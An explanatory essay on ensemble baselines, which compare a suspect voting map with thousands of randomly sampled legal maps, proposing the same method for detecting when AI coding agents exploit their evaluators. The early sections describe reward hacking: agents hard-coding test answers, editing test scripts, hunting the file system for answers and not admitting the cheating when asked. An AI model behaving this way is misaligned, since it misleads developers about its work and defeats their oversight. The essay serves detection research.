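# Ensemble baselines for telling when an optimizer has found an exploit

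## Rigged maps and exploited evaluators

An ensemble baseline is a large collection of alternatives to a suspect object, made under the same rules but without the suspected aim. Mathematicians developed the idea for American voting maps. To judge whether a legislature rigged its map, they have a computer draw thousands of other legal maps without considering party, then see where the real map falls among them. Duchin (2018) reports in *Geometry v. Gerrymandering* that judges in North Carolina and Pennsylvania have found such evidence credible.

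AI developers have a similar problem. An AI system that learns to get high scores may do so by doing the task well or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and developers can't tell which from the score alone. It is an open question whether the mathematicians' comparison can tell the two apart.

### The same votes, different seats

Most American legislators are elected from single-member districts, where only the candidate with the most votes wins a seat. The outcome therefore depends on where the district lines are drawn as well as on how people vote. Gerrymandering means drawing the lines to give one party or group an advantage. The word dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts approved a map with a district that looked to some people like a salamander.

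*Minority Voter Distributions and Partisan Gerrymandering* (Chen, Manne and colleagues, 2019) uses a state small enough to check by hand, a square grid of 25 cells. If each cell is one voter, ten vote for the Dot party and fifteen for the Blank party. A legal map divides the grid into five districts of five connected cells, so three votes win a district. The Dots have 40 percent of the vote, so a proportional result would give them two of the five seats. For the same layout of voters, the paper shows one map that gives the Dots one seat and another that gives them three.

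The result depends on how many Dots are in each district. The table shows one way to reach each total, though the voters' layout limits which rows a mapmaker can draw.

| Dot voters in the five districts | Seats for the Dots |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the Dots win three districts by 3–2, and the Blank party wins the other two by 4–1 and 5–0. The mapmaker packed nine Blank voters into two districts, where six would have been enough to win both, and cracked the remaining six across three districts where they narrowly lose. *Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (2018) explains packing and cracking, the standard terms, as ways to make opponents waste votes, the first on needlessly large majorities and the second on losing candidates. A textbook chapter, *Choosing Your Voters*, uses the same 60–40 split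 and has maps that produce seat splits of 3–2, 4–1, 5–0 and even 2–3, where the smaller party wins most of the seats.

Duchin argues that the usual signs of a gerrymander, odd shapes and lopsided results, are unreliable. In 2018, Republican legislators in Pennsylvania proposed a replacement for their contorted 2011 map. The new map did well on all five compactness formulas that the state's supreme court had specified, but it preserved the old map's extreme partisan skew.

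Massachusetts shows the opposite mistake, which is to treat a lopsided result as proof of a rigged map. Republicans there averaged more than a third of the vote in statewide federal races from 2000 on, yet as of 2018 they had won no House seat since 1994. In the 2006 Senate race, the Republican took 30 percent of the vote, spread so evenly that no mapmaker could have drawn a district he would have won, even by combining precincts that did not touch. Duchin concludes that the only reasonable check is to compare a map with other valid maps of the same state, because they share the same laws, population and geography.

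### Scores without the work

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and look at the results. Training an agent and measuring its performance both require an evaluator to score its work. The evaluator may be a test suite (a set of inputs with known correct outputs), a reward model (a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer) or a judge model (a language model instructed to grade). Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that scores well more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for software, in which passing the test suite earns the agent the reward for solving the task.

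An exploit is a way to raise an evaluator's score without providing the quality its designers wanted to measure. Finding and using exploits is commonly called reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, traces it to training tasks that also give a high reward to unintended solutions.

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the length of the shortest route through any maze, and the test suite consists of three mazes. An agent could submit this:

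```python
def shortest_route(maze):
    known = {maze_1: 14, maze_2: 9, maze_3: 22}
    return known.get(maze, 0)
```

The function passes every test because its answers are hard-coded. It doesn't search for a route, and it returns 0 for a fourth maze.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a program meant to group documents by topic just lists the expected group numbers. Its benchmark sorts exploits into six categories, including padding and flattery, hard-coded answers, interference with the system that runs the tests, rewriting the grading code, and concealing how an answer was produced.

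How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the problem, a solution template, the test script and the test cases. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the hard-coding rate was 2.1 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Code, 0.7 percent for OpenAI's Codex and zero for Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025. On the nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected some correct answers, the rates were 33, 44 and 22 percent, respectively. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the increase makes sense because some of those tests are close to impossible to pass honestly.

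*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models. When Gui removed the answers from the environment, nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's revision history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Even if cheating becomes rarer, evaluators would still need a way to recognize the remaining cases.

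The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. If goal and noise are normally distributed with equal spread, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limits. In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher alters grades. In the adversarial variant, another agent breaks the link in pursuit of its own goals. The standard example is the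 (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The maze function is also an adversarial case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization breaks a measure. If that is right, some of the checking has to happen afterwards, on the outputs.

### Hidden aims and countless alternatives

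When the optimizer is a mapmaker, it is hard to find out directly what they were trying to do, because mapmakers seldom admit to a partisan aim and have other explanations ready. *Introduction* (Duchin, 2021), an opening chapter to a book on redistricting, mentions Maryland's contorted third district, whose shape the chair of the redistricting subcommittee attributed to the need for equal populations.

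Asking an AI agent whether it cheated does not work well either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they misunderstood the rules. Written reasoning can be more informative. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

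Nor can anyone list all the alternatives to see where the suspect one ranks, except with toy maps. A four-by-four grid has 117 legal maps with four districts, and the grid of 25 voters has 4,006 with five. A nine-by-nine grid with nine districts already has more than 700 trillion. Pennsylvania had 9,059 precincts to divide into 18 congressional districts, and Duchin expects that a full count would not finish before the universe ends. A full list is also out of reach for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 different strings of just 100 pieces.

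The score alone gives little indication of how it was obtained. Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases (at most ten) so that hard-coded programs would fail on them. In three cases, Claude Code still passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. Gemini CLI once edited the test script, which counts as reward hacking under their rules, but then submitted a program that was correct by the original script.

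### Reading a result against its alternatives

The remedy in redistricting goes by the name of the ensemble method. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) describes two steps: sample many "reasonable" maps from a distribution that the analyst has spelled out, then see whether the map under suspicion lies far outside the usual range. The sample is the ensemble. (Work on AI often uses the word for something else, a group of several evaluators whose scores someone combines, as in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).)

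Ranking the maps in an ensemble requires a number for each, called the label, such as the number of seats the Dots win. The null distribution is the spread of labels to expect if the suspected aim played no part. For the grid of 25 voters, one can compute the full distribution by fixing the votes, counting the Dot seats under each of the 4,006 maps, and drawing the histogram. MGGG's *Redistricting a 5x5 Grid*, an interactive page from the research group that Duchin founded, does this. It also shows how much the result depends on where people live. Under most layouts of voters, a party with only four voters cannot win a seat, but if the four live close together, over 41 percent of the maps give them one.

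The p-value turns a result's position in the null distribution into an upper bound on the chance of a result at least that extreme if the suspected aim played no part. In Duchin's example, the ruling party of a four-by-four state draws a map that gives it more seats than 114 of the 117 possible maps. At most three maps, including the suspect one, give the party that many seats, so a mapmaker who chose at random would match this result at most 3 times in 117, or about 2.6 percent of the time. Duchin asks for the same pattern in several past elections before calling the evidence persuasive.

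Real cases can be far more extreme. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*, McCartan and Imai (2020) ranked Pennsylvania's districts by Democratic vote share and compared the legislature's map with a reference set of maps. The Democratic share was unusually low in four competitive districts, with p-values of 0.0162 for one and 0.0002 for each of the other three, and unusually high in safe Democratic districts. They interpreted this as evidence that the map packed Democratic voters into the safe districts.

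A p-value of 2.6 percent means that if every state drew its map blindly, about one in 39 would still look this bad. It is not the probability that this particular map was drawn blindly. It also doesn't measure how often the test misses rigged maps. That depends on the test's power, which is the share of rigged maps it flags. A test that never flags anything makes no false accusations but has zero power. Measuring power requires maps whose bias is known beforehand, so Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) generated biased ensembles in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*.

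### The parts of a test

A test of this kind has five parts. Redistricting researchers have working versions of all five, though they still disagree about several. No published work appears to combine the five for AI agents. *Agentmandering* (2025) connects the two fields in the other direction, using language-model agents to draw districts. Applying the redistricting method to AI is therefore a proposal, supported by scattered work on individual parts.

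1. A set of permitted alternatives. For maps the law supplies one: equal populations, connected districts in most states, often compact shapes and unbroken counties, and the protections of the Voting Rights Act. No statute says which programs count as a legitimate attempt at a task.
2. A way to sample from that set. Mapmaking has random procedures that ignore party. For an agent's output, the natural candidate is a reference model, meaning an AI model whose own repeated attempts at the same task serve as the ensemble.
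3. A label. Seats won is the obvious one for maps, and the evaluator's score is the obvious one for agents, although a brilliant solution and an exploit can share the top score.
4. A threshold, which fixes how extreme a label must be before the test flags it. A stricter threshold accuses fewer innocent maps or programs and misses more guilty ones.
5. A step from "unusual" to "exploited". The statistics stop at "unusual", and unusual things can have good explanations. Illinois's fourth congressional district consisted of two separate Chicago neighborhoods joined by a strip of highway, and it came out of a lawsuit to unite two Hispanic communities whose votes separate districts would have diluted. On the AI side, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, argue that one and the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Their example of a breakthrough is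 Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It broke so many conventions that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake, and it helped to win the game.

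## Comparing a map with thousands of random alternatives

The global test ranks a suspect map against a sample from the whole set of legal maps. The analyst first turns the state and its laws into something a computer can search, then draws a large and varied sample, computes a label for every map in it, and works out how surprising the suspect map's rank is. Computing the labels is easy, but drawing the sample takes most of the work and causes most of the disagreement among mathematicians.

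### A state as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. To model a state, the analyst makes a node for every voting precinct and joins two nodes if their precincts share a stretch of border. Each node carries the precinct's population and its votes in past elections. A map with *k* districts divides the nodes into *k* groups. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019), which introduced one of the most widely used samplers, reports that most states have five to ten thousand precincts. Precincts are good units because mapmakers seldom split them and election officials don't report results for anything smaller.

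The law then becomes a set of conditions on the groups, the simplest of which is population balance. Each district's population must be within a small tolerance of the ideal, which is the state's population divided by *k*. In a state of nine million people with nine districts, a 1 percent tolerance allows populations from 990,000 to 1,010,000. Real congressional districts are often much more equal, but DeFord and colleagues think 1 percent is close enough for a comparison, since a mapmaker can usually remove the remaining differences by moving single census blocks without changing much else.

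A district is contiguous if one can get between any two of its precincts along edges without leaving the district. Water complicates this, because someone has to decide which precincts count as neighbors across a bay.

Most states also require compact districts, but very few define compactness. On a graph, analysts can measure it by counting cut edges, the edges whose two ends lie in different districts. Long, winding borders cut more edges. Many states also ask mapmakers to respect county lines. Analysts can count the counties that touch more than one district, though experts have not settled on a measure. To approximate the requirements of the Voting Rights Act, analysts commonly require at least as many districts with a substantial minority share as the previous map had. Party is easy to leave out because the program that draws the maps never receives the election results.

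Nearly every rule therefore involves a modeling choice, and a different choice gives a different set of legal maps. The Supreme Court later objected to this. Even strict rules leave mapmakers a lot of room. Minnesota builds each state senate district from two neighboring house districts, and once the house districts are fixed, there are more than 6 × 10^18 ways to pair them.

### Random walks through the maps

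Randomly generated maps are not necessarily representative. In *Random walks and the universe of districting plans*, DeFord and Duchin imagine someone who takes a favorite map, picks one census unit on the border between districts 1 and 2, and has a computer assign it to one of them by coin flip. A hundred runs put the unit in district 1 in 47 maps and in district 2 in 53. The computer generated all of these maps at random and without using party data, but they differ only in that one unit, so they are useless as evidence about the state's other maps.

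The usual way to get a representative sample is to run a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between positions, with probabilities that depend only on its current position. DeFord and Duchin use a computer keyboard as an example. A finger starts on Q and repeatedly moves to a neighboring key, with each neighbor equally likely. After one step it is on W or A, with probability 1/2 each. After two steps it is on Q or S with probability 1/4 each, or on W, A, Z or E with probability 1/8 each.

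If the chain can reach every position from every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, these probabilities settle to values that don't depend on the starting position. These values are the chain's stationary distribution, and they can be unequal. On the keyboard, a key's long-run share of the time is proportional to its number of neighbors, so the finger spends three times as long on H, which has six neighbors, as on Q, which has two. In a map sampler, the rule for taking steps likewise determines which maps appear often, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

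A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from P to Q exactly as often as from Q to P. Written out, with π for the stationary probability and X for the chance of a step, the condition is

π(P) × X(P→Q) = π(Q) × X(Q→P)

On the keyboard, Q has two neighbors and W has four, so the two sides are 2 × 1/2 and 4 × 1/4, which are equal. The equation is useful because any values of π that satisfy it for every pair of maps give a stationary distribution, so a designer can find one without listing the maps.

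The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs, from any start, to get within a chosen distance of its stationary distribution. Bigger moves usually shorten it. Shuffling a deck of *n* cards by moving one card at a time takes on the order of *n* log *n* moves, while riffle shuffles take on the order of log *n*. Researchers can rarely prove a useful bound for real redistricting problems, so they start the chain from several maps and check whether the results agree. They also keep it running long after the results seem to have stabilized.

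In redistricting, each position in the chain is a whole map. The chain starts at a legal map, every step produces another legal map, and the maps it visits become the ensemble.

### The flip walk

The older of the two main samplers changes one precinct at a time.

1. Among all the ways to move one border precinct into a district next to it, pick one at random.
2. Check the resulting map against the constraints. Taking a precinct away may have broken the district that lost it into two pieces, for example.
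3. If the map passes, it is the next map in the chain. If it fails, go back to the old map and pick again.

A flip walk of this kind visits each map in proportion to the number of such moves available from it. A small adjustment, which makes the walk stay longer at maps with fewer moves, makes every legal map equally likely. The resulting sample works badly as a baseline, though it sounds neutral, because there are vastly more ways to draw a long, tangled border than a short one, and no legislature draws such tangled maps, with or without a partisan aim. DeFord and colleagues started a flip walk on a map of Arkansas in which fewer than 20 percent of the nodes lay on a district border. With no limit on compactness, the share rose above 90 percent and stayed there for almost the whole run.

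The flip walk is also slow. DeFord and colleagues tested it on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, starting with ten vertical stripes as districts, with 40 percent of the cells voting for one party. If those voters fill the 40 columns on the left, the starting map gives them four seats. If they fill the top 40 rows, they make up 40 percent of every stripe and win no seats. Swapping rows and columns turns one layout into the other and leaves the square grid unchanged, so a sampler that had mixed would produce the same spread of seats for both. After a million steps, the flip ensemble was still mainly four-seat maps for one layout and zero-seat maps for the other. Ten thousand steps of recombination gave three, four or five seats in both. In longer runs, a billion flip steps seemed to be enough to overcome the problem on a 60-by-60 grid, but not on a 70-by-70 one.

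### Recombination

Recombination, or ReCom, redraws two whole districts in each step.

1. Pick a random edge that crosses from one district to another, and merge those two districts into one region.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the region, which is a set of edges that connects all its precincts without forming a loop. Removing any one edge from a tree leaves exactly two connected pieces.
3. Look for an edge whose removal leaves two pieces with populations inside the tolerance. If there are several, choose one at random. If there are none, draw a new tree.
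4. Remove the edge. The two pieces replace the two old districts.

The new districts are automatically contiguous, and the old border between them has no influence on the new one. A single step can reassign hundreds or thousands of precincts. *Compactness Statistics for Spanning Tree Recombination* (Clelland, Bossenbroek and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier comparison of recombination and flip chains run from the same variety of starting maps. The recombination chains seemed well mixed after 20,000 steps, while the flip chains had not converged after 10 million. This evidence is empirical, with no theorem behind it. *Balanced Spanning Tree Distributions Have Separation Fairness* (2025) points out that recombination takes exponentially long to mix in the worst case, but calls it efficient for the maps that arise in practice.

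Which maps does it favor? Any tree that splits the merged region into districts A and B must consist of a spanning tree of A, a spanning tree of B, and one edge between them. If T is the number of spanning trees and E(A,B) is the number of edges between the districts, then the number of trees that produce this split is

T(A) × T(B) × E(A,B)

The spanning tree counts dominate this product, and they are large for compact, well-connected districts. For example, four precincts in a row have one spanning tree, while four in a square have four, because removing any one of the square's four edges leaves a tree. DeFord and colleagues estimate that a simple tentacle of two or three precincts makes a district roughly ten or thirty times less likely.

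In *Spanning Trees and Redistricting*, Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2025) give complete counts for the 158,753,814 legal maps that divide a seven-by-seven grid into seven equal districts. They weight each map by the product of its districts' spanning tree counts, which gives the distribution that recombination approximates. Grouping their counts by cut edges shows how much the weighting matters.

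| Cut edges | Share of all legal maps | Share after spanning tree weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 28–32 (most compact) | 0.7% | 65% |
| 33–36 | 27% | 34% |
| 37–42 (least compact) | 72% | 1% |

A test would therefore compare the suspect map mostly with the bottom row under equal weighting and mostly with the top row under spanning tree weighting. The second comparison makes more sense where the law calls for compact districts, and DeFord and colleagues defend it on those grounds. But it is still a choice, because the mathematics doesn't show that a legislature with no partisan aim would pick maps in proportion to their spanning trees.

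### Knowing what the sampler samples

The product above gives recombination's exact stationary distribution when there are two districts, but nobody has found a formula for three or more. An expert witness who uses the original algorithm can say that it roughly follows the spanning tree distribution, but can't say exactly which distribution the ensemble was drawn from.

Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions*, repaired this with a reversible version. It works by refusing some moves at carefully chosen rates. The algorithm picks two of the *k* districts at random and stays put if they aren't neighbors. Otherwise it merges them, draws a tree and cuts it as before, but accepts the new districts A′ and B′ only with probability 1/E(A′,B′). This cancels the last factor in the product. When the districts must be exactly equal, the chance of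 a step from the old map to the new one becomes

(2/k²) × T(A′) × T(B′) / T(A∪B)

where A∪B is the merged region. If the old map's probability is proportional to T(A) × T(B) times the counts for the untouched districts, then multiplying the two gives an expression in which old and new districts play the same role. The reverse move gives the same number, so the reversibility equation holds, and the spanning tree distribution is stationary exactly. When populations only have to be approximately equal, a tree may offer several places to cut, and the algorithm needs another round of refusals to compensate.

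Rejecting so many proposals takes a lot of computation. In state-sized runs, the chain accepted about one proposal in 2,000, and according to the 2025 paper, the reversible version is unlikely to displace faster samplers in everyday use. It is useful instead as a standard for checking them. The local test in the next section also requires reversibility.

The guarantee of a unique stationary distribution assumes that the chain can get from any legal map to any other, but nobody has proved this for real states. It is false on some small grids, where certain maps have no recombination step leading out of them. Researchers know of no such example on a realistic map with larger districts, but the lack of a proof is another reason to start the chain from several different maps.

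Sequential Monte Carlo, the method McCartan and Imai used for Pennsylvania's districts, builds many maps one district at a time. It starts with blank copies of the state and uses random spanning trees to mark off one district on each. For every later district, it draws from the previous round's partial maps and extends them, until all are complete. Weights correct for the fact that the procedure generates some maps more readily than others. Because the method doesn't move from one complete map to the next, it has no starting map to get away from and no mixing time. However, many finished maps can descend from the same few partial maps and so contain identical districts. Cannon and colleagues found in 2025 that the method works best with few districts and may need impractically large samples with more than about ten. They were evaluating a rival to their own algorithm, though McCartan helped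 them make sure they were using it as intended.

The choice of method may not matter much for the question courts care about. Cannon and colleagues ran five tree-based samplers, including the reversible version and sequential Monte Carlo, ten times each on Pennsylvania. The average numbers of Democratic seats were similar. Samplers that move through the maps in such different ways are unlikely to share an error by accident, so their agreement is probably the best practical reason to trust them.

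### The dispute over an early sampler

Confidence was lower a few years earlier. In 2018, Cho and Liu criticized a Markov chain sampler by Fifield, Higgins, Imai and Tarr. They claimed that the sampler failed to draw valid maps at random under realistic population limits, and that it is too hard to tell when a Markov chain has mixed. If they were right, experts could be presenting courts with ensembles that did not represent the range of valid maps.

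Adler and Wang (2019), in *Response to Cho and Liu*, replied that Cho and Liu had left out half of the algorithm. Fifield's team also used tempering, which loosens the constraints or weights part of the time so that the chain can leave a region where it is stuck. Adler and Wang wrote that tempering greatly improves the match to the known target distribution. They added that Fifield's team had used diagnostics for the mixing problem that Cho and Liu called intractable. *Notes on Cho and Liu (2018) and Adler and Wang (2019)*, a page on Fifield's website, links to drafts going back to 2014 to show that the work had included the omitted methods from the start.

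The reply looks convincing on this narrow point, since a test that leaves out one of an algorithm's main parts is a poor test, and readers can check the drafts. But DeFord and colleagues, who had no stake in Cho and Liu's argument, doubted that tempering is enough on a full-sized state. When they tried a related technique, simulated annealing, on Tennessee and Kentucky, the districts grew tendrils into each other and then pulled them back, ending up almost where they had started. They argued that parallel tempering would struggle for the same reason. However, they didn't reproduce Fifield's setup, and they acknowledged that the flip samplers experts use in court include customizations that their own experiments lacked.

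Cho and Liu's broader concern still applies in a milder form. The standard checks can show that a chain has not mixed, but can't prove that it has. Seat counts may also settle long before the maps are a fair sample. That is fine for a test that uses only seat counts, as long as they have settled on the right values.

### From rank to p-value

Suppose the ensemble contains *N* independent draws from the null distribution, and *r* of them have a label at least as extreme as the suspect map's, counting ties. The p-value is

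(r + 1) / (N + 1)

If the suspect map came from the same distribution as the others, it would be one of *N* + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the most extreme. The chance that it lands among the most extreme *r* + 1 is therefore at most (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1). The 1 is added to both counts to include the suspect map itself.

If none of the 10,000 maps in an ensemble is as extreme as the suspect one, *p* is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, the lowest value an ensemble of that size can give. The result is the same whether the true probability is one in a million or one in 10^50. To reach a *p* of one in a million, the analyst needs about a million independent maps.

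Maps from a Markov chain are not independent, since each one is a modification of the last. Suppose a recombination chain needs 200 steps to produce a map that is practically unrelated to the current one. Then 10,000 steps contain about 50 independent draws, and the smallest valid p-value is around 0.02 instead of 0.0001. Analysts can discard an initial stretch of the run, called the burn-in, and keep only every 200th map after that. Many prefer to keep every map, which gives equally good averages in the long run, but then they can't use the full number of maps as *N* in the formula.

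Poor mixing can bias the result in either direction, which is worse than making *p* look too precise. A chain that starts at the suspect map and barely moves will produce thousands of near-copies of it, so a gerrymander will look normal. If the chain starts somewhere else, an ordinary map can look like a gerrymander. For example, on the striped grid with the party's voters in the top 40 rows, the flip ensemble consisted mostly of maps that gave the party zero seats. A map that gave it four would have looked like an extreme outlier, even though recombination shows that four seats is an ordinary result.

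This would be easier in the proposed test for AI agents, because a reference model starts each attempt from scratch, so the attempts are independent.

Checking many labels also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who checks 20 independent features of an innocent map, with a threshold of 0.05 for each, has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one. *Projective Averages for Summarizing Redistricting Ensembles* (McCartan, 2024) shows how this can mislead people who look at maps. It compares Oregon's 2021 congressional map, which Democrats passed on a party-line vote, with an ensemble of 5,000 maps generated by sequential Monte Carlo, with district populations within 0.5 percent of equal. McCartan colored every precinct according to whether its district was more or less Democratic than the district it would usually belong to. He then did the same for seven random maps from the ensemble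 and invited readers to guess which of the eight was real. The real map is hard to pick out because even a typical map has unusual areas. A test corrected for multiple comparisons did distinguish it, flagging almost the whole state under the real map and nothing under the seven random ones.

### Three thousand maps of North Carolina

The method reached the Supreme Court in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, decided in June 2019. North Carolina's Republican legislators had instructed their mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, to preserve their 10–3 majority in the state's congressional delegation. "Partisan Advantage" was one of the official criteria, and a committee chair said he wanted ten Republicans and three Democrats because he didn't think an 11–2 map was possible. In 2016, Republicans won 53 percent of the vote and ten of the 13 seats.

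The aim was public, and the plaintiffs used ensembles to show its effect. Justice Elena Kagan describes two of them in her dissent, which FindLaw reproduces with the majority opinion.

| Ensemble | Criteria | At least one more Democrat than the real map | Most common range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 maps | The legislature's own, minus partisan advantage | 100% | Three or four more (77%) |
| 24,518 maps | Generic ones, such as compactness and contiguity | Over 99% | Two or three more (over 70%) |

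In the ensemble of 3,000, every map gave the Democrats at least four seats, and most gave them six or seven. If the draws were independent, the p-value is 1/3,001, or about 0.0003. In the larger ensemble, up to 1 percent of the maps may have matched the real one, so the p-value could be as high as 0.01. That is weaker evidence, but still strong.

The size of the gap between the map and the alternatives matters too. If nearly all the alternatives give the same result, a map can rank last out of 3,000 and still give the other party only one seat fewer than they do. In North Carolina, most of the alternatives differed from the real map by several seats out of 13.

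The expert computed the labels for the 3,000 maps using the same combination of seven past elections that Hofeller had used to draw the real one. This was sensible because it evaluates the map by the results its maker could have expected rather than by later results. The majority still distrusted predictions from past votes. It cited a Pennsylvania map that Democrats had challenged without success, under which they gained four seats two years later and took an 11–8 majority of the delegation. Kagan answered that the lower courts had used the data mapmakers themselves rely on.

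### Why the baseline is not proportional

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that claims of partisan gerrymandering are always based on a wish for proportional representation, which the Constitution doesn't require. Comparing a map with an ensemble doesn't assume that seats should be proportional to votes. Massachusetts is the clearest example because its Republicans are evenly spread. Clelland and colleagues cite a study by Duchin and others which found that, across a wide range of past elections, every possible congressional map of the state would have produced nine Democrats and no Republicans. A formula that compares votes with seats would flag all of those maps as gerrymanders, while an ensemble would show that 9–0 is normal for the state.

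Kagan compared Massachusetts with Maryland. Republicans win about 35 percent of the statewide vote in both, but in Maryland they cluster on the Eastern Shore and in the northwest corner, and for years they reliably won a district in each. In 2011 Democrats redrew the northwestern district, moving about 360,000 people out and 350,000 in, when the census required a change of only 10,000. Democrats then won seven of the eight seats at every election up to the ruling. A judge who compared each map with what the state would have drawn without the partisan aim would object only to Maryland's, while one who wanted proportional results would object to both.

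Pennsylvania shows how subtle these geographic effects can be. In 2016, Democrats won 49.65 percent of the state's two-party vote for president and 49.28 percent for Senate. Under the neutral maps of Cannon and colleagues (2025), the presidential votes would have given them an average of 7.0 of the 18 House seats, and the Senate votes only 5.8. Both averages are well below nine, which is half the seats, and they differ by more than one seat even though the vote shares differ by less than half a point. That seat difference comes from where the two candidates' voters lived, and nobody could have seen it by looking at a map. During the litigation, a class of eighth graders also drew a map of the state. Under both sets of votes, their map produced the most common result in the ensemble, while both of the legislature's maps favored Republicans more than most of the neutral ones.

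The neutral baseline is not necessarily fair, as Cannon and colleagues state. It may leave a party or a minority group with much less than its share simply because of where people live. The ensemble only separates the effect of geography and the rules from that of whatever else went into the map.

### Which baseline, and how much is too much

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts can't decide partisan gerrymandering claims. The majority accepted that the maps were highly partisan by any measure, but objected that ensembles don't give judges a legal standard. It made two criticisms of them.

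One objection was that the baseline depends on the criteria for drawing maps, which differ between states and change over time. The people who write the criteria are often the ones under suspicion. Different criteria would move the median map toward one party or the other, so the same map could be legal or illegal depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. The majority called this "indeterminate and arbitrary."

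Kagan considered this variation an advantage. She thought judges shouldn't impose their own idea of a good map. They should start with the state's criteria, remove the partisan one, and see how far the real map strays from maps generated with the others. If Arizona wants competitive districts and Iowa wants whole counties, each gets an ensemble built on its own preferences. In her view, states may choose any neutral criteria but may not depart from the resulting range of maps for partisan gain.

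In the two North Carolina ensembles, the typical result shifted from three or four extra Democrats under the legislature's criteria to two or three under the generic ones, although other differences between the experts' methods may have contributed. So the baseline is not fixed, as Roberts said. But the real map was an outlier against both ensembles, and when a result holds under every reasonable set of criteria, it doesn't much matter which set is correct. Roberts's objection is stronger in closer cases, and strongest where mapmakers choose their criteria with the test in mind.

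The majority also asked how far from the median map would be acceptable, whether 20 percent, 40 or 60. Kagan replied, "This much is too much," about a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives. The majority answered that this was "not even trying to articulate a standard or rule." Kagan also pointed out that judges constantly decide whether a risk or a harm is "substantial" without attaching a percentage. The majority responded that statutes and long practice guide judges in those areas, whereas the Constitution offers no guidance here.

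The majority was right that neither a p-value nor the distance from the median determines how surprising a map must be before a court should throw it out. Someone has to choose that threshold, as with every threshold in law and science. But it is hard to see why the difficulty of choosing one should protect a map that would fail under almost any choice.

The ensemble also cannot identify the mapmakers' motive. In North Carolina the legislators had announced theirs, but Kagan expected legislators to stop doing so as soon as courts began to punish them for it. Plaintiffs would then have to prove intent by ruling out every other explanation.

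The decision closed the federal courts to these claims but left state courts free to hear them. Later in 2019, a North Carolina court struck down the state's legislative maps under the state constitution, and an ensemble analysis by the mathematician Jonathan Mattingly played a key role in the case. Cannon and colleagues (2025) count at least 11 states where litigants have used ensemble evidence since the 2020 census. They note that all nine current justices have signed opinions, some of them dissents, that treat such evidence as potentially useful, either in *Rucho* or in a 2023 case about Black voters in Alabama. Duchin was an expert witness in the Alabama case and so has an interest in this reading, but the opinions they quote support it.

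## Testing a map by making small random changes

A p-value from a Markov chain ensemble relies on the unproven assumption that the chain has mixed, and an opposing expert can point this out in court. The local test doesn't need that assumption. It starts a random walk at the suspect map, changes one precinct at a time, and checks whether the map's bias disappears along the way.

Someone who wants to win as many seats as possible in a state has to place the borders very carefully, so random changes to those borders will nearly always reduce the advantage. On an ordinary map, random changes can increase or reduce a party's advantage.

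### One walk from the suspect map

*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2017) turned this idea into a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The test works with any reversible chain, including the flip walk.

1. Choose a label that measures bias, and fix a number of steps *k*.
2. Start at the suspect map and take *k* random steps. Together with the suspect map, this gives *k* + 1 maps.
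3. Find the share of these maps that are at least as biased as the suspect map, counting the suspect map itself. Call this share ε (epsilon). The suspect map is then an ε-outlier on its walk.
4. The p-value is √(2ε).

By the theorem behind the last step, if the suspect map were drawn at random from the chain's stationary distribution, it would be an ε-outlier on its own walk with probability at most √(2ε). For example, if the suspect map is the tenth most biased of the ten million maps on its walk, then ε is one in a million and *p* is about 0.0014.

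The theorem holds for a walk of any fixed length. The chain doesn't have to mix or even be able to reach every legal map. A longer walk helps only because it can produce a smaller ε. If no later map in the walk is as biased as the first, quadrupling the number of steps halves the p-value.

### Why few maps can be local outliers

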